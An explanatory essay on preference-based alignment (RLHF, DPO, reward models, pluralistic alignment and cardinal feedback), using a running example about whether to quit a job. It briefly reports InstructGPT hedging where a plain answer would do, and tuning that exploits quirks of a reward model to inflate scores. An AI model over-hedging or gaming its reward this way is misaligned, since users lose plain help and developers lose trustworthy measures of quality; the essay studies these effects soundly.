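# Preference-based alignment and questions of tone, caution and helpfulness that have no single correct answer

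## How preference comparisons are used to train a model

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods that adjust a language model's behaviour using judgements about which of two answers is better. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions helpfully. Further training teaches it to do so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that this further training has included learning from comparisons for GPT-4, Claude and other leading assistants.

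The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt (the user's question or instruction), two answers to it, and a label that records which answer a judge preferred. The judge is usually a person, called an annotator, and sometimes another language model.

Suppose a person whose savings cover six months of living costs asks an assistant whether to quit a job and start a business. A cautious answer opens with the risk that the business may need longer than six months to pay a wage, then turns to what the person might gain. An encouraging answer opens with the opportunity, such as independence and the chance to work on one's own idea, and mentions the limited savings later. A balanced answer gives the two sides equal room. All three use the same facts and are equally accurate, but they differ in risk framing, which means how prominently, how early and how strongly an answer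 presents the dangers. A model trained on a preference between any two of them can therefore learn about framing but not about the facts.

### From written answers to comparisons

Before collecting comparisons, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the full sequence to GPT-3, a pretrained model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on written answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and produced InstructGPT after two further stages. In the first stage, whoever writes the answer to the job question chooses the framing that the model learns to imitate.

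Writing such answers takes time and skill. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that judgements about which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. An earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Few people could steer a simulated hopping robot through a backflip, but the robot learned the movement from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, in which a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip.

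Training on comparisons can also make a model better at writing replies than the people who write for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to compose high-quality assistant replies, then had crowdworkers compare them with replies from Anthropic's preference-trained model. The crowdworkers chose the model's replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this figure because the test may not represent real tasks.

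Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as ratings out of ten. In a separate test, they gave the learning program exact numerical rewards from the simulator instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were harder to fit. On Atari games, neither signal was consistently better.

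The last reason matters most for questions of tone. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but no similar program can check whether an answer is kind. In *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods, Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, and one of his examples is "Which tone is kinder?" Bai and colleagues similarly argue that human feedback has its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. This is a good argument for asking people about the job question, but they may still disagree about whether the cautious or the encouraging answer is better.

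### How the pairs come about

The wording of the task shapes the labels, and the two 2022 projects approached it very differently. OpenAI's contractors followed detailed written instructions that asked for answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even then, a contractor could favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, contractors were to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help. These rules help a fair amount when one answer contains an error. But a contractor comparing three accurate answers about leaving a job has little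 to go on except the last rule, which depends on personal taste.

Anthropic's crowdworkers had far looser guidance. They held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely as they saw fit, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. But at one point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

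The instructions given to the people who compare answers can affect a model's tone. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a plain answer would have done. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so hedged answers won comparisons and the model learned to hedge. They did not test this explanation, but any lesson about caution would have to reach the model the same way, from written instructions through contractors' comparisons.

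Interfaces also differ in how they let annotators judge two equally good answers. In the 2017 robot experiments, annotators could choose "equally good" or "unable to compare". Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "unable to compare" judgements. OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The interface encouraged ties between answers that seemed similar in quality, but the team dropped the ties before training. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply, on a scale that, Lambert points out, had eight points and no midpoint. Bai and colleagues then removed the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Lambert reports that almost everyone now reduces rankings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

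To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled just once, although its roughly 40 contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If the contractor who sees the job question prefers the cautious answer, that choice looks the same in the data as a choice of a true answer over a false one.

Developers can also replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers according to a rubric people write in its prompt. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes several judge prompts. In one, the judge reads a Reddit question with two answers, predicts which answer readers are more likely to upvote, and outputs 1 or 2. In another, the judge decides whether a single response is harmful, and the listed warning signs include "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". Advice about quitting a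 job is consequential, so this prompt, unlike the Reddit one, gives the judge a written reason to mark down the encouraging answer. Whoever writes the rubric therefore partly decides the framing in advance.

### Fitting a reward model

A pile of pairs says nothing directly about an answer that nobody compared. To get from pairs to a general measure of quality, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer exchanged for one that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then the chance that a judge prefers A is

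P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and the chances stay close to 50% when the scores are nearly equal. If one answer leads by 1 point, its chance rises to about 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

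The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to the job question leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. A score therefore has no meaning in isolation, and the comparisons alone give no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

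Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the annotator chose the cautious answer over the encouraging one. If the reward model scores them equally, the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the cautious answer scores 2 points higher than the encouraging one, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The training procedure averages the loss over all the pairs and adjusts the reward model to lower that average. Because the adjustment changes the whole network, it also changes the scores of answers to other prompts, so a preference about one person's savings could affect advice to somebody else.

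To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on about 72% of the time and those of the unseen group about 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed among themselves. This is evidence that a reward model can generalize to new annotators, but the test was fairly narrow because the annotators were similar and the same company had recruited and instructed them all.

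### Tuning the language model

The remaining stage gives the usual method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Nobody has to label anything new at this point. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for it, with no human labels attached. The aim is to maximise

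average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is the language model as it stood before preference tuning, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To compute it, one samples answers from the tuned model, divides each answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.

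The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They tuned language models against one reward model and used the other to score the results independently. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent improvement came from quirks of that particular reward model. The penalty limits how far tuning can exploit these quirks. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it also keeps the model's answers varied instead of letting them collapse into a single high-scoring one.

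RLHF is laborious because it involves several models and constantly generates new text. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Under the objective above, the ideal tuned model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. One can therefore calculate the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from how much more or less probable the answer is under the tuned model than under the reference model. The constant cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. This lets DPO train the language model directly to predict the annotators' choices.

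Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The change is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. If the cautious answer was chosen over the encouraging one, training makes the cautious answer more probable relative to the encouraging one. The divergence penalty enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and has no separate term. Raheja and Pochhi add that the constraint holds only at the ideal solution and does not restrain the steps leading to it, which they think makes DPO more prone to overfitting.

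In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO also takes less compute and is simpler to run. But it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same chosen-or-rejected labels, so a developer who switches from RLHF to DPO gains no new information about why an annotator preferred the cautious answer, or by how much.

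## The argument that many prompts have several acceptable answers

Every preference pair has a winner, even if neither answer was better. When the losing answer contains an error, training on the label teaches the model something true. Critics of preference tuning argue that for many prompts the label has no such basis. Their argument has five steps:

1. For many prompts, more than one answer is accurate and within the rules.
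2. These answers differ in tone, in risk framing, or in how they balance help against caution.
3. Informed people choose differently among them, or have no settled choice.
4. A label that names one winner therefore records something other than correctness.
5. Training that treats the label as a mark of correctness teaches the model a choice that nobody has justified.

The conclusion is only that nobody had a reason to teach the model one way of answering the job question rather than another. The way it learns might still be perfectly good.

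### Whether one answer could still be best

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if people can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. If someone asks when to start a business, a correct answer is that six months of savings will run out in six months if the business earns nothing. "Wait until you have saved a year's costs" and "start now, while you have few commitments" are both reasonable answers. Popularity is a doubtful test, however, because large parts of a population can share a false belief. The argument therefore needs a stricter test that also requires an acceptable answer to be accurate.

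Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for prompts with several acceptable answers in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a group of 20 judged whether each of three model-written answers was acceptable, rather than picking the best one. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers each won approval from at least two of the three judges. Requiring approval from all three lowered the figure to 21.5%. The researchers had picked prompts on which cultural or religious background might matter, so the study cannot show how often everyday prompts have several acceptable answers.

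The 79% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted about 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The more useful finding is that in 70% of cases, a person who could accept several answers did so.

A sceptic can reply, often rightly, that the answers only seem equally good because nobody knows enough about the person asking. The encouraging answer might be clearly best for someone who has wanted to start a business for ten years and kept finding excuses, and the cautious one for someone who has already quit two jobs on impulse. This missing knowledge probably explains a good deal of disagreement, but the annotator who labels the pair lacks it too, so the label cannot record which answer is best for that person.

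Some choices may also stay open however much one knows. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving where neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better career. Many people would still not call it better, which suggests that the careers were not equal. Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that her separate argument that such careers are comparable at all may be circular. Even if it is, the choice could still have no single best answer, because neither of two incomparable careers is better than the other. A stronger objection is that people are merely unsure which career is better and mistake their uncertainty for a fact about the careers.

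Even if staying and quitting are on a par, the answers about them may not be. An answer that lays out both options and states that neither is clearly better might be better than the other two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a good assistant along these lines, as one that recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed one, and does not pretend to know which option is best. This favours the balanced answer to the job question. But balanced answers can differ in which option they put first and how vividly they describe a failed business, so several of them are acceptable too.

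The opposite worry is that people will treat a question as open when the evidence has settled it. Suppose the person plans to live on a scheme that promises returns of 10% a month. An answer that gave equal space to the opportunity and the danger would be badly wrong. Sorensen and colleagues accept that models can produce false balance if developers define the range of reasonable answers poorly. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models at the time struggled to do this.

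The ordinary job question can raise a milder version of the same problem. If most businesses of that kind take over a year to pay a wage, an answer that mentions savings only in its last line could mislead the reader even if every sentence is true. So there is more than one acceptable way to frame the risk, but only within limits, and checking each sentence for accuracy will not show whether an answer stays within them.

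### Why people choose differently

Disagreement may also come from error, since anyone who works through hundreds of pairs will misread some of them. The agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors doesn't measure how much of their disagreement was due to carelessness. Later annotation studies have tried to measure the causes of disagreement. In principle, error differs from other disagreement because an annotator will usually correct a mistaken label once someone points it out.

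Leaving errors aside, there are four reasons why the job question might have several acceptable answers.

Two answers are tied if, for example, one says the savings will last "six months", the other says "half a year", and they are otherwise identical. An annotator who has to choose between them will choose more or less at random, so the developer loses nothing by discarding the pair.

Two answers can give the same advice and warnings, but one may be chatty and the other formal. People care about this difference, and some will find the chatty answer grating. Which answer is better for a particular reader depends on what that reader likes, and an annotator's label is poor evidence of that.

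Annotators may disagree because the prompt leaves out a fact about the user, such as whether a partner's salary covers the rent. Those who imagine such a partner may choose the encouraging answer, while those who imagine a single parent choose the cautious one. The two groups might well agree if the prompt included the fact. The best reply may be one that neither group saw, which asks about other income before giving advice.

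Annotators may disagree because their values conflict. One may think an adviser should above all protect people from losses they cannot undo, while another thinks adults who have made a plan deserve help with it. They could still disagree even if both knew everything about the person's rent and savings.

When values conflict, some people have a strict ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. A parent for whom a secure home trumps independence has a definite answer to the job question. Others have no such ranking and may have what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, where they prefer neither option but do not regard the two as equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic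 country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom.

People with no settled preference will still pick an answer if the interface requires one, and minor details may then determine which one they pick. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a 100-point scale. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing but were worded differently, and the average rating shifted by 17.7 points between them. The survey is so small that this is only weak evidence. The average shift also seems hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only about 13% of participants ever shifted by 15 points or more.

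### What the label records

Preference data marks one answer "chosen" and another "rejected", whether the choice reflects a tie, a matter of taste, a missing fact or a conflict of values. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create the appearance of agreement, since the data will always contain a winner. In their study, the answers labelled C came first on only 14 of the 107 prompts, but most of the judges found them acceptable on 73. Part of that gap depends on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

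A defender of preference tuning could object that the Bradley-Terry model does not treat the winner as correct. If annotators split evenly between the cautious and encouraging answers, the two will get roughly equal scores, which fairly summarises the annotators' views. But this requires several people to label the same pair, or many people to label similar ones. Because the next stage of training favours whichever answer scores higher, even a slight majority for caution can also push the model a long way towards caution.

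Developers can also reasonably claim the right to a house style, just as a bank can tell its advisers to mention risks first or a newspaper can tell its writers to avoid exclamation marks. If a developer decides that its assistant should open with the risks and gives a reason, the choice is justified and the argument fails for that case. An annotator who checks whether an answer follows the rule is judging a kind of correctness.

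Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much preference tuning already works like this. In their view, annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a standard the developer has given them, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they would want for themselves.

How well this defends the labels depends on how specific the standard is. If the standard is as broad as OpenAI's was, annotators decide the framing by their own taste, and the company ends up with a house style it never chose. The five-step argument is therefore strongest where the written rules don't settle the answer.

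Even when a rule is detailed, it can be hard to tell whether a model has learned it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) considers organisations that make decisions under different policies. In one domain, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely their way of deciding matched the intended one. A bank that checked only the models' final advice could miss this difference.

### What it would mean to capture the trade-off

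People who say that a model should "capture" the trade-off between caution and encouragement may have any of three aims in mind. The least demanding is for the model to always give an acceptable answer. A model that opened every reply to the job question with the risks would meet this aim if it was accurate and did not mislead. A second aim is to give each person the answer that suits them, such as caution for someone who keeps quitting jobs and encouragement for someone who has always hesitated to leave one. A third is to reflect the spread of views among some group of people.

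Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, which only partly match these aims. Their terms apply to a model that receives a prompt and returns an answer:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | On the job question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers, or one answer that combines them | Sets out the case for waiting, the case for quitting now and any other reasonable view |
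| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies | Leads with the risks when told that the user puts security first |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Leads with the risks 60% of the time if 60% of that population would |

Overton pluralism, the first kind, is named after the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable. It requires a model to present all the reasonable answers, not just one. This suits advice well because it encourages the person to deliberate. However, it needs long replies, and Sorensen and colleagues suspect that preference tuning may work against it because people like assertive answers. Developers can still train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a version of RLHF intended to teach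 a single small model to offer several perspectives.

Steerable pluralism comes closest to giving each person the answer that suits them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of it. But somebody has to specify the perspective, and a person asking about a job rarely starts by describing their attitude to risk. An assistant that guesses from the person's age or nationality may stereotype them, a danger that Sorensen and colleagues raise about broadly defined groups. Developers must also decide which perspectives to allow.

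Distributional pluralism matches the aim of reflecting a spread of views. It is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to advise someone, because the framing a person received would depend on chance. It would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, unless the developer first excluded them. Sorensen and colleagues add that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

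These aims leave open who decides what counts as success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that claims about pluralism should specify whose judgements define it, whether those of an entire population, a country or a smaller group. For example, a framing that most adults in a country find sensible may seem timid to people who run small businesses.

The aims also require different training data. Ordinary preference pairs can help a model avoid unacceptable answers, since annotators often reject answers that contain errors. Learning which framing suits whom requires information about the person who chose, and learning the spread of views requires labels from many people on the same or similar pairs, so a single anonymous label is not enough for either.

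### Preferences as the goal and as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They call a set of assumptions "preferentist": that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that being rational means maximising expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), and that an aligned system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They object to all of these assumptions, and three of their objections apply directly to the job question.

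A preference shows which option someone thinks is better, but not why. People base their preferences on reasons and on values such as honesty or security, and a model that never learns the reasons is unlikely to predict what they would endorse in a new situation. An annotator might favour the cautious answer because the user has only six months of savings, or because the answer was shorter. Only the first reason implies a different answer for someone with five years of savings.

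Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single number cannot represent a preferential gap, where a person finds two options hard to compare. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so a reward model cannot record the gap. They warn that a system that ignores such gaps might steer people into the careers it rates as best before those people have formed a preference. They accept that a single score may work well enough in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

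Finally, preferences change. The person may prefer encouragement today and wish in a year that someone had been blunter. One remedy is to aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because people's values can change without the people becoming better informed, and this remedy then can't determine which preferences the system should follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that current methods treat preferences as uniform and fixed.

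Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards that fit its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. Everyone affected would negotiate those standards. This gives some guidance on the job question, since a good assistant would respect the person's freedom to decide, but it does not settle what the first sentence should be. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but argues that negotiation could end up endorsing harmful values if some of the parties hold them. It proposes fixing a floor of non-negotiable objectives first. Such a floor could rule out the fraudulent investment scheme, but it would probably permit all three original answers about the job.

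The main reply in defence of preferences is that they can be useful evidence of what is good without being the same thing. Economists have debated this for much longer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, concede that satisfying people's preferences is not the same as making them better off, since people sometimes act on false beliefs and do not always pursue their own interests. They argue that preferences still reliably indicate what is good for people who care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept something similar when they describe annotators' choices as data from which a machine can learn a standard.

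Labels on the job question fall well short of Hausman and McPherson's conditions, because the annotator's own interests are not at stake and the annotator knows almost nothing about the person whose interests are. A user who compares two answers to their own question comes closer, as in Lambert's example of ChatGPT showing a user two answers side by side. But a user asking the job question would have to choose before finding out how the business went. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that even people's self-interested preferences need to be shown reliable enough to serve as evidence of their well-being.

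Some philosophers hold a stronger view of preferences, that satisfying a person's informed preferences is what makes that person better off. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports this view. If it is right, a fully informed user's choice would be more than evidence of which response is better for that user. But the view gives little support to ordinary labels, because an annotator's choice is not the user's informed preference.

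A developer also has to decide which preferences to use. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that treating preferences as evidence gives no more support to one way of measuring well-being than to another. A developer could ask people which answer about the job they liked on the day, or which they were glad of a year later. If people preferred the encouraging answer on the day and the cautious one a year later, treating both results as evidence would not tell the developer which to train on.

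## Theory: what a single comparison records and loses

Suppose a developer has decided whose preferences count, and one person, or a group whose members all judge alike, labels every pair of answers. The next section covers the further problems that arise when people disagree. Each label records which answer is better, but not how much better, why, or whether both answers were good or both were bad.

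When both answers to the job question are misleading, the comparison still produces a winner, and the label looks the same as if both answers were excellent. Reward scores cannot separate the two cases either. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) notes that comparisons fix no zero point. No score therefore marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

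Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what happens when people must choose between two options without a settled preference. They model a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks the options separately. Someone who wants a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible, and also to spare their family, is conflicted when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers, but only indifferent when choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which neither conflict nor indifference matters, because all indecision becomes random noise in the choice. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

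Other preferences concern the whole pattern of a model's answers. A judge may want an assistant to save its warnings for unusual dangers, since people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. Whether the job answer should open with a warning then depends on how many other answers do, which the judge can't see. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that comparisons on single prompts cannot reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities, even to a learner who knows they might exist. Their examples are simple decision rules, but they argue that the result also applies to language models because it is about the information in comparisons.

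### Why order is not enough to choose a model

If a developer only had to pick one answer to one prompt, knowing which answer the rater preferred would be enough. The strength of the preference matters because training changes the answers to many prompts at once, and improving one answer can make another worse.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall, by 100 units to 0.4.

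A general theorem shows that no algorithm using only ordinal data, which record only which answer is better, can pick the most preferred feasible model for every possible set of preferences and every set of feasible models, no matter how many comparisons it has. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the reference model.

The proof needs only two feasible models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second gives the better-toned answer to the job question. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they label every pair identically. But one cares more about the medical question and the other about the job question, so they want different models. An algorithm that receives only the labels gets the same input from both and has to return the same model, which is wrong for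 at least one of them. Economists call this an identification failure because the data fit two sets of preferences that lead to different choices, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that always succeeds, but it doesn't establish how often real algorithms fail. Counting wins works well if one model is better on every prompt, or if all the improvements matter about equally. The theorem also assumes that a judge would label the same pair the same way every time. Real judges are inconsistent, and the Bradley-Terry model uses that inconsistency to estimate how strong a preference is. The estimated reward gap between two answers is larger when a judge picks the cautious one 95 times in 100 than when the judge picks it 60 times.

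Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often people choose one answer over another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical information to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry would give both improvements the same large reward gap. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the gap is also very sensitive to small changes in preference rates near certainty. Going from 99% to about 99.3% of choices adds as much to the reward gap as going from 50% to 60%. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can therefore count for more than an important one that people find hard to judge.

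Whitfill and Slocum tested whether training makes such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. They conclude that DPO improves some answers at the expense of others without information about which matter more. This is plausible, but labeling mistakes may explain some of the 27%, because the loss on a mislabeled pair should rise as the model learns what the judge usually prefers.

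### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal feedback, which also records how much better an answer is. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For each pair, they stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum then used a variant of DPO, which they call CDPO, to train models so that the reward gap between the two answers matched the stated amount. With enough data and accurate amounts, this approach always finds the best feasible model.

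One of their examples of a low value concerns tone. Two answers explained what people mean by "nuclear family", one formal and informative and the other chatty, and the labeller valued the difference at 0.13. The value was 6.34 for another pair, in which one answer explained data structures and the other was just a spreadsheet error message.

On held-out pairs, CDPO predicted the stated values with 55.92% lower squared error than DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the values contain information that Bradley-Terry misses. But CDPO had an advantage because it was trained to minimise this error and DPO was not.

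Their first training experiment tests this more directly. Labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, gave a value for each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training could adjust only the mix between the two models, so DPO amounted to picking the model that won more prompts. DPO favoured the model the labeller preferred overall in 83% of 401 cases, and CDPO did so in 90%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (These two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right if the labeller rated the models equal.) Using the strength of preferences therefore helped, though counting wins was usually enough to pick the right model. The researchers had also piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the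 difference between the methods.

In the second experiment, a reward model judged the answers. CDPO was trained on the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, and DPO only on which answer won. CDPO's answers scored 50% higher on average under the same reward model, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much exact preference strengths would help if people could report them without error.

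The third experiment used the labellers' real values to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

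CDPO won about 55% more often than the other model on Arena-Hard, but both lost nearly every time. The two scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The style result matters most for the job question. Whitfill and Slocum used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sort the pairs, with a definition of style that included tone. DPO did better than CDPO on the style pairs, presumably because CDPO gave them less weight. The percentages could come from as few as nine pairs, so the size of the difference means little. But if labellers place little value on tone, recording the strength of their preferences will lead a model to learn less about it, which is appropriate unless they underrate it.

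There are several reasons to doubt the stated values. The labellers did not pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly, but people have little experience of paying for kinder wording. The dataset mixes values in dollars with values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Dividing each labeller's values by their spread makes the scales comparable only if all the labellers care about their answers to a similar degree. On a small set that several people labelled, agreement was about 67%. The labellers were also valuing answers to other people's questions, a weakness that ordinary labels share.

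Coarser measures might avoid some of these problems. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that people find exact values hard to report but can more easily say whether a preference is strong or weak, a distinction many datasets already record. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead infers strength from how long people take to choose. In its simulations, the method recovered preference strength better than Bradley-Terry, although the advantage shrank as response times became noisier.

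### From a reward gap to a share of answers

Even if the reward gap is exactly right, the tuned model may not give each answer as often as the judge would choose it. To see why, one needs the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective. Write p(y) for the tuned model's probability of answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / ref(y) )

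where Σ is a sum over all possible answers. Dividing by β and putting everything under one logarithm gives

Σ p(y) log( ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / p(y) )

Now let Z be the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define

p\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

These are proper probabilities, since dividing by Z makes them add up to one. Substituting them gives

log Z − Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p\*(y) )

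The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best tuned model is therefore p\*, the form that DPO relies on.

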